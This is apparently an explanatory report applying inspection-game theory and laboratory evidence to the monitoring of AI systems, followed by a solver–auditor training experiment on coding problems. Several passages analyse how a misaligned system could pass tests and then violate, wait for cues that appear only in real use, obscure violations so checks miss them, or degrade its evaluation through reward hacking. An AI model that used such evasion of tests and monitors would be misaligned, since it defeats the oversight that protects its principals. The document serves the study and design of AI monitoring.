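With nine tests, the system's forecast chance of passing is 0.2%. But its best response is to violate only one time in ten, which raises its chance of passing to 39%. The chance that it passes and then violates is about 40 times the forecast for that outcome.

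The extra tests are still worth having, since they reduce that chance from 25% to 3.9%, mainly by making the system violate less often. A system that plays its best response will pass at least 36.8% of the time, however many tests the developer adds. The share of systems that fail is therefore a poor measure of how much the tests help.

Small changes to the payoffs can alter the result completely. Kovařík and colleagues also allow the system to gain something from complying in use. Their formula implies that, with 1,000 tests, a system that gains at least 1/1,001 as much from complying as from violating does best by never violating. If it did violate, it would risk losing the gains from 10,000 tasks in exchange for a few violations.

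Small differences between tests and use have an equally large effect in the opposite direction. In another version, some inputs contain a clue that could appear only in use, or only in a test. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain such a clue and no test does. The system can then comply on everything else, pass every test and commit about 100 violations in 10,000 tasks. Even 100,000 tests would not catch it. With k tests, waiting for a clue is the system's best policy whenever the share of real tasks containing one exceeds 1/(k + 1), so more tests make waiting more attractive.

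If clues are instead common in tests and rare in use, an input without a clue is probably a real task. The system then violates on such inputs, and more tests do raise the developer's chance of catching it. A developer therefore needs to know where the differences between tests and use would appear to estimate how much another thousand tests would help.

Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into these models. In the version without clues, a developer can make the expected harm as small as it likes by adding tests. This result no longer holds if the system sometimes recognises real use, or if it can do harm that the developer cannot distinguish from compliance. A misaligned system that can do such harm never needs to comply, and the tests only push it towards these undetectable violations.

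### Why updating the estimate may not help

A company could replace the old records with new ones after each change in its checks. In the inspection game, this can go on forever. Suppose the monitor and the system take turns, each switching to its best response to what the other did last:

| Month | Monitor | System | Forecast loss per task | Actual loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks everything | Complies | 1 | 1 |
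| 2 | Checks nothing | Complies | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Checks nothing | Violates on every task | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | Checks everything | Violates on every task | 1 | 1 |

In month 5 the system complies again, and the cycle restarts. The monitor forecasts correctly in three months out of four, but its average loss is 3 per task, three times the loss in the mixed equilibrium.

Using the whole record instead of the latest month changes the pattern but doesn't remove it. Garrido-Merchán works through matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Each player responds to the other's average behaviour so far. After 20,000 rounds, both have shown heads 50.25% of the time, close to the equilibrium of 50%. But in each round, each player picks one side for certain, and the runs on one side keep getting longer. A monitor that updated its checks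 this way could check at about the right average rate over several years and still be predictable in any particular week.

Smaller adjustments do not necessarily help either. In a continuous version of the game, each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that currently raises its own payoff. With the step size that Garrido-Merchán uses, each step takes the players about 0.5% further from the equilibrium. If they instead take a trial step and then use the payoffs there to adjust from where they started, they get about 0.5% closer each time. The trial step works because it takes the other player's movement into account.

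Perdomo and colleagues prove that re-estimation converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curving upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount) and a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in behaviour. They show that it can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. The inspection game does not meet the condition on behaviour, because cutting the rate of checks from 21% to 19% takes violations from none to all.

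In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) finds the exact boundary between forecasts that settle and forecasts that don't when the response is linear. Suppose, for example, that 10% of tasks would have violations if the company forecast none. For each percentage point in the forecast, the company adds checks that lower the actual rate by b percentage points. Each month's actual rate becomes the next forecast. With b = 0.5, a first forecast of 5% is followed by 7.5%, 6.3% and 6.9%, and the forecasts settle at 6.7%. With b = 1.5, the forecasts are 5%, 2.5%, 6.3%, 0.6% and 9.1%, swinging further each month.

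Hardt proves that forecasts of this kind converge from any starting point only if b is below 1, but that a company can restore convergence by shrinking each new forecast towards zero. If it divides each forecast by 1 + δ, the condition becomes b < 1 + δ. With b = 1.5 and δ = 1, the forecasts settle at 2.9%, below the 4% at which forecast and outcome would agree. The company can calculate the 4% from the 2.9% if it knows b, which it can find from three consecutive forecasts, even if they are swinging apart. If forecasts go from 5% to 2.5% and then to 6.3%, a fall of 2.5 points has produced a rise of about 3.8, so b is 1.5. A company can therefore measure the system's response from its own records, provided that the response is linear and nothing else has changed.

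Even if re-estimation settles, the company may not have found its best policy. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model, which is the best one for the data it produces, from an optimal model, which has the lowest loss once its effect on the data is counted. In the inspection game, the mixed equilibrium is stable, but the company loses 1 per task there and about 0.2 under the best commitment. A monitor that only responds to recorded behaviour has no reason to switch from the equilibrium to the commitment, because continuing to check a compliant system always looks wasteful.

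### When the system makes the checks worse

The examples so far treat the quality of a check as fixed. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) compares this with a situation in which the system's own behaviour degrades the evaluation. In the model, a system divides a limited amount of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluation measures. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how much the evaluation, rather than the principal's actual aims, drives the system. If an aspect matters to the principal by an amount w and the evaluation rewards it by an amount r, the system gives it a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w. If the evaluation does not measure the aspect, the system gives it a weight of only (1 − λ)w.

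Wang and Huang prove that the system then puts too little effort into what the evaluation leaves out. For example, suppose two aspects matter equally, the evaluation measures only one of them, w and r are both 1, and λ is 0.5. The measured aspect then has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the system puts 80% of its effort into the measured aspect and 20% into the other, while the principal would want an even split.

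In the Goodhart regime, the system works around a fixed evaluation, so the principal can improve matters by measuring more. In the Campbell regime, the system spends part of its effort making its output harder to assess, so the evaluation covers less. One conjecture is that a system will enter the Campbell regime once its capability passes some threshold. Another is that just above this threshold, a more capable system may leave the principal worse off.

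Wang and Huang have proved neither conjecture. Both conjectures rely on the assumption that an evaluation's coverage never increases as the system becomes more capable, which they describe as plausible but not undeniable. The argument for a threshold also requires the net benefit of degrading the evaluation to rise steadily with capability, which they have not verified in general.

The inspection game shows how a threshold of this kind could arise. Suppose the system can obscure a violation so that a check detects it only half the time. A violation still gains 2 and the penalty is still 10. If obscuring the violation reduces the system's payoff by 0.5, an obscured violation is worth 2 − 0.5 − 5y when the monitor checks a share y of tasks. The monitor must then check more than 30% of tasks to deter it, rather than 20%. If obscuring reduces the payoff by 1 or more, 20% is still enough. A company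 could therefore see no sign of the problem until a new version of the system can obscure violations with a smaller loss of payoff. The detection rate measured on earlier versions would then also be wrong.

### When a best response is too strong an assumption

Replacing recorded behaviour with a perfect best response can also mislead. In Kovařík and colleagues' game, the best response is to violate at random on about one task in 1,000, across copies that share no memory. *Do Language Models Mix?* found that language models struggle to hit a set rate without a randomisation tool, and a system that misses the best rate can be much less likely to succeed. With nine tests, the best rate is 10%, which gives the system a 3.9% chance of passing them all and then violating. That chance falls to 1.2% if it violates 30% of the time and to 0.9% if it violates 1% of the time.

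A company that plans for the best response may therefore run tests it does not need. Suppose it wants less than a 1% chance that a misaligned system passes the tests and then violates. If the system violates half the time regardless of the tests, six tests are enough. Against a best response, the company needs 37. If the system does not adapt, the company spends time on the other 31 tests and learns little from them.

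The system may also lack the information it needs to evade the monitor. In Burnat and Davidson's model, the firm avoids detection because it knows the audit dates. When they kept a random schedule private and made the firm guess the dates, the auditor caught the firm in all 30 simulated runs, and the exposure fell from 400 to 257. An auditor that assumed the firm always knew the schedule would have undervalued random audits.

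Even when the risk is real, caution can keep harmless systems from being certified. Singh notes that an evaluator can avoid every violation in use by certifying nothing, so evaluators can be compared fairly only if they pass harmless systems at the same rate.

Outside zero-sum games, a perfect best response is not even the cautious assumption. Game theorists describe an imperfect player with a quantal response, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. Garrido-Merchán lists it as the outcome of learning methods that reward some randomness in the player's choices. In a common form, the probability of a violation is

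1 / (1 + e^(−u/τ)),

where u is the system's expected gain from violating and τ measures how erratic it is. In the basic inspection game u is 2 − 10y, and with τ = 2 the monitor's losses are:

| Checks | Loss if the system plays its best response | Loss if it responds with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1 | 5.7 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 2.9 |

At a 10% checking rate, assuming a best response overstates the loss, because a noisy system passes up some violations that would benefit it on average. At 30%, the same assumption understates the loss, because a noisy system still commits some violations that would not. Noise is therefore another reason to check well above the 20% threshold.

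Kovařík and colleagues argue against waiting for stronger evidence of strategic behaviour before designing tests around it, because developers might not detect such behaviour when it first appears and solutions may take time to develop. This is a reason to prepare early, but it does not establish that a particular system is close to its best response.

A company that cannot tell how well its system responds to inspection can still compare policies across the range of possible responses, from no change in behavior to the best response. In the log example, a company that inspects in half of the months loses 1.4 more than one that never inspects if the system keeps tampering in 2% of months, but 9.5 less if the system plays its best response.

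## Laboratory experiments with people

The mixed equilibrium of the inspection game makes the odd prediction that a change in one player's payoffs should alter only the other player's behaviour. Laboratory experiments are well suited to testing this because the experimenter sets the payoffs, so the predicted rates are exact, and a computer records every violation, including those that no inspector checked. Researchers who work from police or tax records have neither advantage. Rauhut and Junker (2009) point out in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* that some field studies find that punishment deters crime and others do not.

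### A higher fine for theft

In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) tested the prediction with 196 subjects, who first earned money in a quiz. A computer then made half of them inspectors and the other half players who could steal, and they kept these roles for 30 periods. In each period, the computer formed new groups of two players and two inspectors. Each player could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could check one player at a cost of 5 points and earned 10 points for uncovering a theft. A caught thief paid a fine of 6 points in half of the periods and 25 in the other half.

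Groups changed every period, so subjects had little reason to build a reputation, and the one-shot equilibrium is the natural benchmark. Players should steal in 5/10 = 50% of periods whatever the fine. Inspectors should check in 5/6 = 83% of periods under the low fine and 5/25 = 20% under the high one. Half of the sessions began with the low fine and half with the high fine. Rauhut and Junker report the rates below, where each range covers the middle half of the 15 periods:

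| | Predicted | Observed, low fine first | Observed, high fine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts, low fine | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Thefts, high fine | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspections, low fine | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspections, high fine | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less under the high fine, but the drop was much smaller than the predicted 63 percentage points. Theft also fell, which the equilibrium rules out. In an early analysis of the data, *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*, Rauhut (2006) estimated that the high fine lowered inspections by 15 percentage points and thefts by 21.

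Undetected thefts changed much less. In the sessions that began with the low fine, the theft rate fell from about 60% under the low fine to about 40% under the high one, and the inspection rate fell from about 52% to about 36%, using the midpoints of the ranges. If thefts and inspections were independent, the share of opportunities that ended in an undetected theft fell only from 29% to 26%. It would have fallen to 19% if inspectors had kept checking at the old rate. A forecast that was right about the fall in theft but assumed a constant inspection rate would therefore have predicted three times the actual improvement. The equilibrium prediction was even less accurate, because it implies that the share would rise from 8% to 40%.

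At the same midpoints, neither side was close to a best response. Under the low fine, a theft gained 5 − 0.52 × 6 = 1.9 points on average, yet players passed up 40% of their chances to steal. Under the high fine, a theft lost 4 points on average, yet players still stole 40% of the time. A moral objection to stealing could explain the first result but not the second. Inspectors also moved only part of the way toward a best response, although a check gained them 1 point on average under the low fine and lost them 1 point under the high fine.

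### Slow learning and noisy choices

Rauhut compared the subjects' choices with fictitious play, a learning model in which each player responds to the average of what opponents have done so far. He concluded that people learn slowly in inspection games. The subjects had only 15 periods to adjust to each fine.

Rauhut and Junker then simulated the experiment with players who learn this way but make errors. Without errors, theft and inspection rates swing widely, but their averages match the equilibrium, even though the players do not know each other's payoffs. The researchers added errors in two ways.

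In the first version, each player's estimate of what the opponent will do is a weighted average of past experience and a random number between 0 and 1. As the weight on the random number grows, players rely less on experience and more on their own payoffs. If the estimates were entirely random, players would steal in 83% of periods under the low fine and 20% under the high one, and inspectors would check half the time under either fine.

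In the second version, the error affects the whole decision. A player steals if

(1 − ω) × (expected gain from stealing) + ω × η > 0,

where the expected gain is scaled to lie between −1 and 1, η is a random number in the same range, and ω is the weight on chance. Inspectors follow a similar rule. At ω = 1, everyone acts by coin toss. Rauhut and Junker found that ω of about 50% reproduced the observed combinations of theft and inspection rates, while no amount of error in the first version did.

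The predicted theft rate was already 50%, so random choices by the players cannot change it on their own. Errors affect theft by changing how often inspectors inspect. Under the low fine, they pull inspections down from 83% towards 50%, and theft rises because it becomes profitable. Theft falls under the high fine, where errors pull inspections up from 20%. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are imperfectly rational.

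That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Rauhut and Junker chose the value of ω by comparing the simulations with the data they wanted to explain, and they acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise they assumed. The simulations show that plausible kinds of error could produce the pattern. Another possible cause is that the inspectors had little money at stake. According to Rauhut's early analysis, a point was worth 10 cents to a player but only 2 cents to an inspector, so an unnecessary check cost the inspector 10 cents.

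### Stronger incentives to inspect

If the equilibrium prediction is right, a principal who wants less theft should change the inspectors' payoffs. In the same game, doubling the reward for uncovering a theft from 10 to 20 points should halve the theft rate to 25% and leave the inspection rate unchanged. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this kind of change with 200 subjects. Theft fell, as predicted, but inspections rose, so the inspectors again responded to their own payoffs.

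Rauhut calls people's response to their opponent's payoffs a strategic incentive effect and their response to their own payoffs an own incentive effect. Both experiments found both effects. A higher fine reduces thefts and inspections, and fewer inspections let more of the remaining thefts go undetected. Stronger incentives for inspectors reduce thefts and raise inspections, so undetected thefts fall for both reasons, although the principal has to pay for the extra inspections. The experiments therefore support Tsebelis's advice to change the enforcers' payoffs, even though they contradict his claim that the penalty makes no difference.

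### The same pair for seventy rounds

Bianco's objection to Tsebelis was that real inspectors and offenders meet repeatedly. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016), in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, studied this case with 178 subjects in fixed pairs of an employer and an employee. Each pair played at least 70 rounds, and from then on each round had a one in five chance of being the last. In every round the employee chose whether to work or shirk while the employer chose whether to inspect:

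| | Employee works | Employee shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Employer inspects | Employer 30, employee 20 | Employer 10, employee 15 |
| Employer does not inspect | Employer 45, employee 20 | Employer 5, employee 35 |

In the one-shot equilibrium, employers inspect 75% of the time and employees shirk 75% of the time. Repeating the game allows better outcomes, but it cannot sustain a pattern in which the employee always works and the employer never inspects. An employee who shirked once would gain 15 points. Threatening to return to the one-shot equilibrium would not deter this, because the employee earns 20 points a round there, the same as from working.

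Some employers could also spend up to five points per round on sanctions or rewards, each point lowering or raising the employee's earnings by three. Sanctions make the threat effective because they can push the employee below 20. A full reward lifts an employee who works without an inspection from 20 to 35, as much as undetected shirking would bring, and still leaves the employer with 40. In a single round, a selfish employer would use neither, so the one-shot prediction stays at 75% for both rates. Over the first 70 rounds, the rates were:

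| What the employer could do | Inspections | Shirking |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect only | 70% | 46% |
| Sanction, but only after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
| Reward, but only after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Sanction at any time | 55% | 29% |
| Reward at any time | 32% | 15% |

Even without sanctions or rewards, employees shirked much less than the predicted 75% of the time, and the rate stayed fairly stable instead of drifting towards that level. At a 70% inspection rate, shirking earned them an average of 21 points and working earned 20, so they were almost indifferent. The employers' behaviour is harder to explain by the payoffs of a single round, because with shirking at 46%, an inspection lowered an employer's average earnings for that round by about 6 points. They may have inspected to keep the employee working in later rounds, which a one-shot model leaves out.

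Sanctions seem to have worked mainly as a threat. When employers could sanction only after an inspection, employees caught shirking did so again in the next round 48% of the time if they had received the maximum sanction and 50% of the time if they had received none. Employers chose whom to sanction, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of a sanction. The size of the incentive also mattered. In further sessions where each point the employer spent changed the employee's earnings by only one point, neither instrument had a significant effect.

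The success of unrestricted rewards depended on employers being able to tell from their own earnings whether the employee had worked, even when they did not inspect. They needed to inspect only to get the evidence for withholding the wage. AI monitors usually cannot judge the work without inspecting it. A monitor that has to read a code change to learn whether it contains a shortcut cannot reward honest work it has not read. It is closer to the employers who could act only after an inspection. Among those employers, sanctions and rewards reduced shirking equally, but employers with sanctions inspected 20 percentage points less often.

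### Responses to a fixed inspection rule

In the experiments discussed so far, the inspector was another subject, who could change the rate of checks at any time. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) replaced the inspector with a fixed rule, so it tests how people respond to a committed monitor. Theory predicts that violations stop abruptly once the rule makes compliance the better choice.

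The rule came from a 1988 model that Winston Harrington built to explain why firms often comply when inspections are rare and fines low. It divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group. In the experiment, participants in the lenient group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars, while those in the strict group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. Participants caught in a violation in the lenient group moved to the strict one. Those who were inspected in the strict group and found to be complying had either a 10% or a 90% chance of returning to the lenient one.

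The prospect of returning to the lenient group can make people comply even when the expected fine is too low to deter them. Suppose complying costs 200. The expected fine in the strict group is only 150, so a participant who considered one period at a time would violate. But a participant who violates can never leave the strict group. Each sequence had a 90% chance of continuing after every period, so someone who violated throughout would expect to lose 1,500. With a 90% chance of return after an inspection, someone who complied in the strict group and violated in the lenient one would expect to lose only 877. With a 10% chance of return, that loss rises to 1,737, and violating throughout becomes the better choice.

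The 114 participants each made 61 decisions. The table compares these expected losses, calculated from the model's formulas, with the violation rates that Cason and Gangadharan observed in the strict group:

| Cost of complying | Chance of return | Expected loss if complying in the strict group | Expected loss if always violating | Predicted violations | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
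| 100 | 90% | 468 | 1,500 | 0% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 875 | 1,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 200 | 90% | 877 | 1,500 | 0% | 37% |
| 200 | 10% | 1,737 | 1,500 | 100% | 49% |
| 375 | 90% | 1,592 | 1,500 | 100% | 64% |
| 375 | 10% | 3,245 | 1,500 | 100% | 81% |

Violations rise only gradually down the table. At a cost of 200, raising the chance of return from 10% to 90% should have cut violations from 100% to zero, but they fell only from 49% to 37%. The fall was somewhat larger once participants had experience, from 47% to 29% in the last three of the seven sequences.

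Cason and Gangadharan fitted a quantal response model of noisy choice that also allowed for risk aversion. Their best estimate of risk aversion was zero, so they attribute the gradual response to noise. Every participant violated at least a third of the time and complied at least 15% of the time, so the average was not a mixture of people who always comply and people who always violate.

Noise around the expected losses may not fully explain the violations. The second and third rows of the table have almost the same expected losses, yet participants violated more often when complying cost 200 than when it cost 100. They seem to have given extra weight to what they had to pay immediately.

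### Fines that people see and checks that they do not

Deterrence by commitment also requires that the other side can learn the rate of checks, but in many settings it learns only the penalty. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) report a preregistered experiment on what people infer from the penalty alone. They put 675 subjects into groups of three for a single round. One member of each group could take 1,500 points intended for the German Red Cross. Another chose the probability of detection, from 25% to 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. The fine was between 100 and 1,900 points. Depending on the treatment, either the third member or the member who chose the detection probability set it, or the computer drew it at random.

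Potential takers always knew the fine but never the detection probability. The experiment measured their beliefs by asking them to guess the detection probability at each possible fine and paying them for correct guesses. It did not compare hidden with visible monitoring.

Enforcers chose higher detection probabilities at higher fines when a person had set the fine, but not when the computer had drawn it. Potential takers missed this relationship. Their average guess of the detection probability changed by no more than about 5 percentage points between the lowest and the highest fine in any treatment. About a third expected more monitoring with a higher fine and about a third expected less, so their errors largely cancelled out in the average. Individual guesses were typically more than 30 percentage points from the probability the enforcer had chosen.

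Participants took the money less often when fines were higher, as the payoffs imply even if beliefs about detection stay the same. At a fine of 100, taking the money pays on average unless the chance of detection is above 94%. At a fine of 1,900, that threshold falls to 44%.

The enforcers' behaviour seems to contradict that of Rauhut's inspectors, who checked less when the fine rose, but Friehe and colleagues did not pay their enforcers for catching anyone. A selfish enforcer would always have chosen the lowest probability of monitoring, so any additional monitoring reflects a wish to protect the donation or to punish the taker. The evidence on high fines is also limited, because few people set them. When a person chose the fine, it was 1,900 in only four groups.

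### From people to AI systems

The results for inspectors apply most directly to AI oversight, because many AI systems have human monitors. If a company penalises its coding system more heavily, its reviewers may reduce their checks as Rauhut's inspectors did, by less than the equilibrium predicts. The company would then lose only part of the penalty's benefit.

These experiments are a more reliable guide to the direction of an AI system's response to incentives than to its size. People violated less when violations were less profitable, and a system that training rewards for undetected shortcuts has the same reason to respond. The gradual response in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment also resembles that of the language model in Wang and colleagues' audit experiment, which did not follow the expected fine exactly. But the noise in human choices has different sources from the noise in a model's,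 and the human data can't be used to predict how steeply a particular system will respond.

What the system can observe should matter at least as much as it did for people. Friehe and colleagues' subjects reacted to a fine as soon as they read about it. A system that adapts only through training reacts to a penalty only after the monitor has applied it, so a heavier penalty that is almost never applied may have little effect. A system that can plan might respond to a written announcement, as people do, but it could misjudge the rate of checks as badly as they did.

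Other findings depend on traits that an AI system may lack. Employers and employees in Nosenzo and colleagues' experiment may have cared about fairness, since employers often chose rewards that brought the two sides' earnings close together. Enforcers in Friehe and colleagues' experiment gave up money to protect a charity. A language model may have learned similar norms from human text, but a company would have to test for them in its own system. Cason and Gangadharan's estimate of no risk aversion comes from people who earned a median of $12.75, so it is weak evidence of how they would behave with their jobs at stake. An AI system's attitude to risk depends on how its developers trained it.

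Trained systems also get far more practice than Rauhut's subjects, who had 15 periods with each fine. A system may go through thousands of rounds of training against the same monitor. If people departed from the equilibrium because they learn slowly, a system with more practice could come closer to it, and so could the monitor. A harsher fine would then deter fewer violations than it did in the laboratory, and a company that relied on Rauhut's theft rates would overestimate its effect.

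## Experiment: a solver and an auditor trained against each other

Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model for 6,000 steps each. One copy, the solver, wrote code or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, looked for bugs in the code. The solver corresponds to the system being monitored, the auditor to the monitor, and wrong code to a violation. A third component, the controller, changed both models' rewards during training.

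### The game in the paper's notation

In the basic model, the solver gives an aligned answer with probability p_align, and the auditor audits with probability p_audit. Audits are always correct. The solver receives r_M if an audit finds its answer misaligned, and r_A otherwise. A misaligned answer also earns the solver an extra gain, Ω, whether or not it is audited. Agarwal and colleagues include this gain because ordinary training may favour a plausible wrong answer over an admission of uncertainty.

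The auditor receives r_catch for catching a misaligned answer. Every audit costs it r_audit, and auditing an aligned answer costs a further r_fp. The symbols correspond to the inspection game as follows:

| Symbol in the paper | Meaning | Inspection game | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ω | Solver's gain from a misaligned answer | g | 2 |
| r_A − r_M | Solver's loss when an audit catches it | p | 10 |
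| r_audit | Cost of an audit | k | 1 |
| r_catch | Auditor's reward for a catch | Replaces L | 10 |
| r_fp | Extra cost of auditing an aligned answer | None | 0 |
| p_audit | Rate of audits | y | 20% |
| 1 − p_align | Rate of misaligned answers | x | 10% |

If Ω is above zero but smaller than r_A − r_M, and r_catch is larger than r_audit, the only equilibrium is

p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp) and p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

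These formulas give the rates in the table. The new term, r_fp, makes the outcome worse for the principal. If auditing an aligned answer reduces the auditor's payoff by 1 more, the solver is aligned only 82% of the time instead of 90%, because auditing is then worthwhile only if more answers are misaligned.

### Why the rewards change during training

The principal wants the solver to always be aligned and the auditor never to audit, because audits use resources. This is an equilibrium only if the solver gains nothing from a misaligned answer (Ω = 0).

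The principal could still choose fixed rewards whose equilibrium is very close to this state. If r_catch and r_A − r_M were both 1,000 in the worked example, the solver would be aligned 99.9% of the time and the auditor would audit 0.2% of answers. However, Agarwal and colleagues point out that the mixed equilibrium is not in general a stable attractor, so two models that each learn from current payoffs may circle it instead of settling there. Such rare audits would also give the solver few penalties to learn from.

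Their alternative is to adjust the rewards while the models are still moving. Training raises the audit rate when the auditor's margin,

r_catch − r_audit − p_align × (r_catch + r_fp),

is positive, and lowers it when the margin is negative. Suppose the solver has reached 95% alignment in the worked example. The margin is then 9 − 9.5 = −0.5, so auditing starts to decline. If the principal now raises r_catch from 10 to 30, the margin becomes 29 − 28.5 = 0.5, and auditing recovers before the solver has learned to exploit its absence. The method relies on the models changing gradually, since players that jumped to their best responses would leave no time for a correction. Agarwal and colleagues do not prove that adjusting the rewards will keep the models near the principal's preferred state.

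### The two training loops

In the coding experiment, the principal's payoff is 1 for a correct solution that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a wrong solution that the auditor catches, and 0.1 for an abstention. The payoff is 0 for an answer that runs out of space, −0.3 for a correct solution that the auditor flags, and −1 for a wrong solution that the auditor misses.

A reward profile is a list of 12 rewards and penalties for the two models. The controller has a library containing a default profile and seven variants. The default gives the solver a reward of 0.1 for either abstaining or making an uncaught error. One variant raises the reward for abstaining to 0.55, and another replaces the reward for an uncaught error with a penalty of 0.55.

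Each round of the outer loop has five steps:

1. The controller chooses a profile.
2. The solver trains for 75 steps while the auditor's weights stay fixed. It writes eight answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.
3. The updated solver writes new answers to the same problems. The auditor trains on them for 75 steps under the same profile, while the solver's weights stay fixed.
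4. Both models work on held-out problems, and a program runs the code to calculate the average value to the principal.
5. The controller updates its estimate for the chosen profile, and the next round continues from the current models.

The controller uses Thompson sampling, a type of bandit algorithm. Bandit algorithms choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs they can learn only by trying them. For each profile, the controller keeps an average of the values measured after using that profile, and the weight of each result shrinks by 10% per round because the models keep changing. Before each choice, it adds random noise to every average, with more noise for profiles it has tried less, and picks the profile with the highest total. In a preliminary test with two tiny neural networks, several bandit algorithms ended with similar values, and Thompson sampling converged early.

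Agarwal and colleagues also varied the length of a round while keeping total training almost constant. Compared with 80 rounds, the final result was better with 40 longer rounds and worse with 160 shorter ones. They suggest that a measurement is weak evidence about a profile if the models have not had time to adapt to it, though they ran each schedule only once.

### Results on coding problems

Both models started as Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, an openly available coding model that is small by current standards. They trained for 80 rounds on 3,609 programming problems. The solver could submit a Python program or abstain. If it submitted one, the auditor saw the problem and the program, and could abstain or write a one-line test meant to expose a bug.

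Agarwal and colleagues compared the controller with three baselines trained for the same number of steps. In the "fixed default" run, both models trained under the default profile throughout. In the "fixed binary" run, the solver earned 1 for a correct program, the auditor earned 1 for catching a wrong program or passing a correct one, and all other outcomes earned 0. In the "solver only" run, the solver took all the training steps and earned 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise.

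They measured how often the solver submitted wrong code, which they call hallucination, on 200 held-out problems with eight attempts at each. The rate was 0.619 of all samples at the start of the controller run:

| Training | Wrong submissions at the end, share of samples | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | 0.286 | Positive |
| Fixed default | 0.598 | Negative |
| Fixed binary | 0.608 | Near zero |
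| Solver only | 0.622 | Not compared |

The controller's rate was 52% below that of the best baseline, but each row comes from a single training run. The published error bars reflect only the choice of test problems and omit variation between runs, which can be large when two models are learning from each other. The gap is too wide to be explained by the choice of test problems, but one run is not enough to establish how reliably the method produces it.

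### More abstentions, with little improvement in the code

A solver can submit fewer wrong programs by writing better ones or by declining to answer. To find out how the final solver used abstention, Agarwal and colleagues blocked it from abstaining. Its programs then failed on 58% of all held-out samples and on 86% of the problems where it would have abstained. The 58% is only a little below the 61.9% at the start, although failures were counted slightly differently in the two cases. Most of the fall in wrong submissions therefore came from abstaining.

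If the solver's other answers stayed the same and none ran out of space, these figures imply that it abstained on about 34% of samples. Abstaining on a random 34% would have cut wrong submissions to about 0.38, but the solver cut them to 0.286. So it had learned something about which problems it was likely to get wrong, and for many users that would be an improvement.

A low rate of wrong submissions is also of little use if the solver rarely submits an answer. In a further solver-only run, Agarwal and colleagues gave a reward of 0.1 for abstaining and left the other rewards unchanged. The solver learned to abstain on 97.5% of samples. Its rate of wrong submissions was 0.010, far lower than the controller's, but it solved only 1.5% of problems.

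This collapse was not a best response. A solver that always abstains earns 0.1 per problem, so it should attempt any problem it has more than a 10% chance of solving. In the main solver-only run, 62.2% of samples were wrong, so attempting everything could have earned up to 0.38 per problem. As in Wang and colleagues' experiment with random audits, the payoffs alone would have poorly predicted what training produced.

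### How much the auditor contributed

By round 46 of the fixed-default run, the auditor was declining to object to 99.7% of the programs it saw. Agarwal and colleagues regard this as a direct example of the problem in their theory, in which a better solver gives the auditor less reason to inspect.

Another possible explanation is that the auditor wasn't very good at finding bugs and may have stopped looking even though they were still common. At the end of that run, 59.8% of samples on the held-out problems were still wrong, so there was plenty to catch unless errors were much rarer on the training problems. But the default profile penalizes poor tests. The reward is 1 for a catch, −1 for a false alarm, −0.15 for a test that misses the bug, −2 for an invalid test and 0.05 for leaving a correct program alone. Suppose 60% of programs are wrong, and the auditor's tests are always valid, catch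 30% of the bugs and wrongly fail 30% of the correct programs. The average reward is then about zero for writing a test every time and 0.02 for staying silent.

Once the auditor flags no errors, the default profile gives the solver no reason to abstain, because an uncaught error earns the same reward as an abstention (0.1) and a correct program earns 1. The binary and solver-only baselines also rewarded the two equally, at zero, but four of the controller's eight profiles gave a higher reward for an abstention than for an uncaught error. Under the profile that penalises uncaught errors by 0.55, the solver does better to abstain whenever its chance of success is below 42%, even if the auditor never catches anything.

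This is possible because the experimenters ran tests on every program, including those the auditor had passed, and based the rewards on the results. In the inspection game, the system keeps the full gain from a violation the monitor misses, whereas here every error counted in the rewards. The experiment therefore does not test the game's main prediction, that a heavier penalty for the solver would reduce audits without changing the error rate.

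To separate the two models' contributions, Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different stages of the controller run and measured the value to the principal:

| | Auditor at the start | Auditor at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Solver at the start | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| Solver at the end | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Most of the gain came from the solver. With the final solver, replacing the original auditor with the fully trained one added only 0.04. The best pair, at 0.29, combined the final solver with the auditor from round 22, so later training did not make the auditor more useful. These comparisons used fixed policies, so neither model could adapt to its new partner. If training had continued with the auditor from round 22, the solver might have learned that auditor's weaknesses.

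The auditor's objections also did little to help the solver repair its code. When the solver from the controller run could revise a program after reading the auditor's test, 10 wrong programs became correct and 13 correct ones became wrong. In the fixed-binary run, revision corrected 15 programs and made 4 correct ones wrong. When a 3-billion-parameter auditor trained against the 7-billion-parameter solver, the pair reached a value of 0.17, a result more favourable to the idea of weaker monitors.

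### Whether the controller found better rewards

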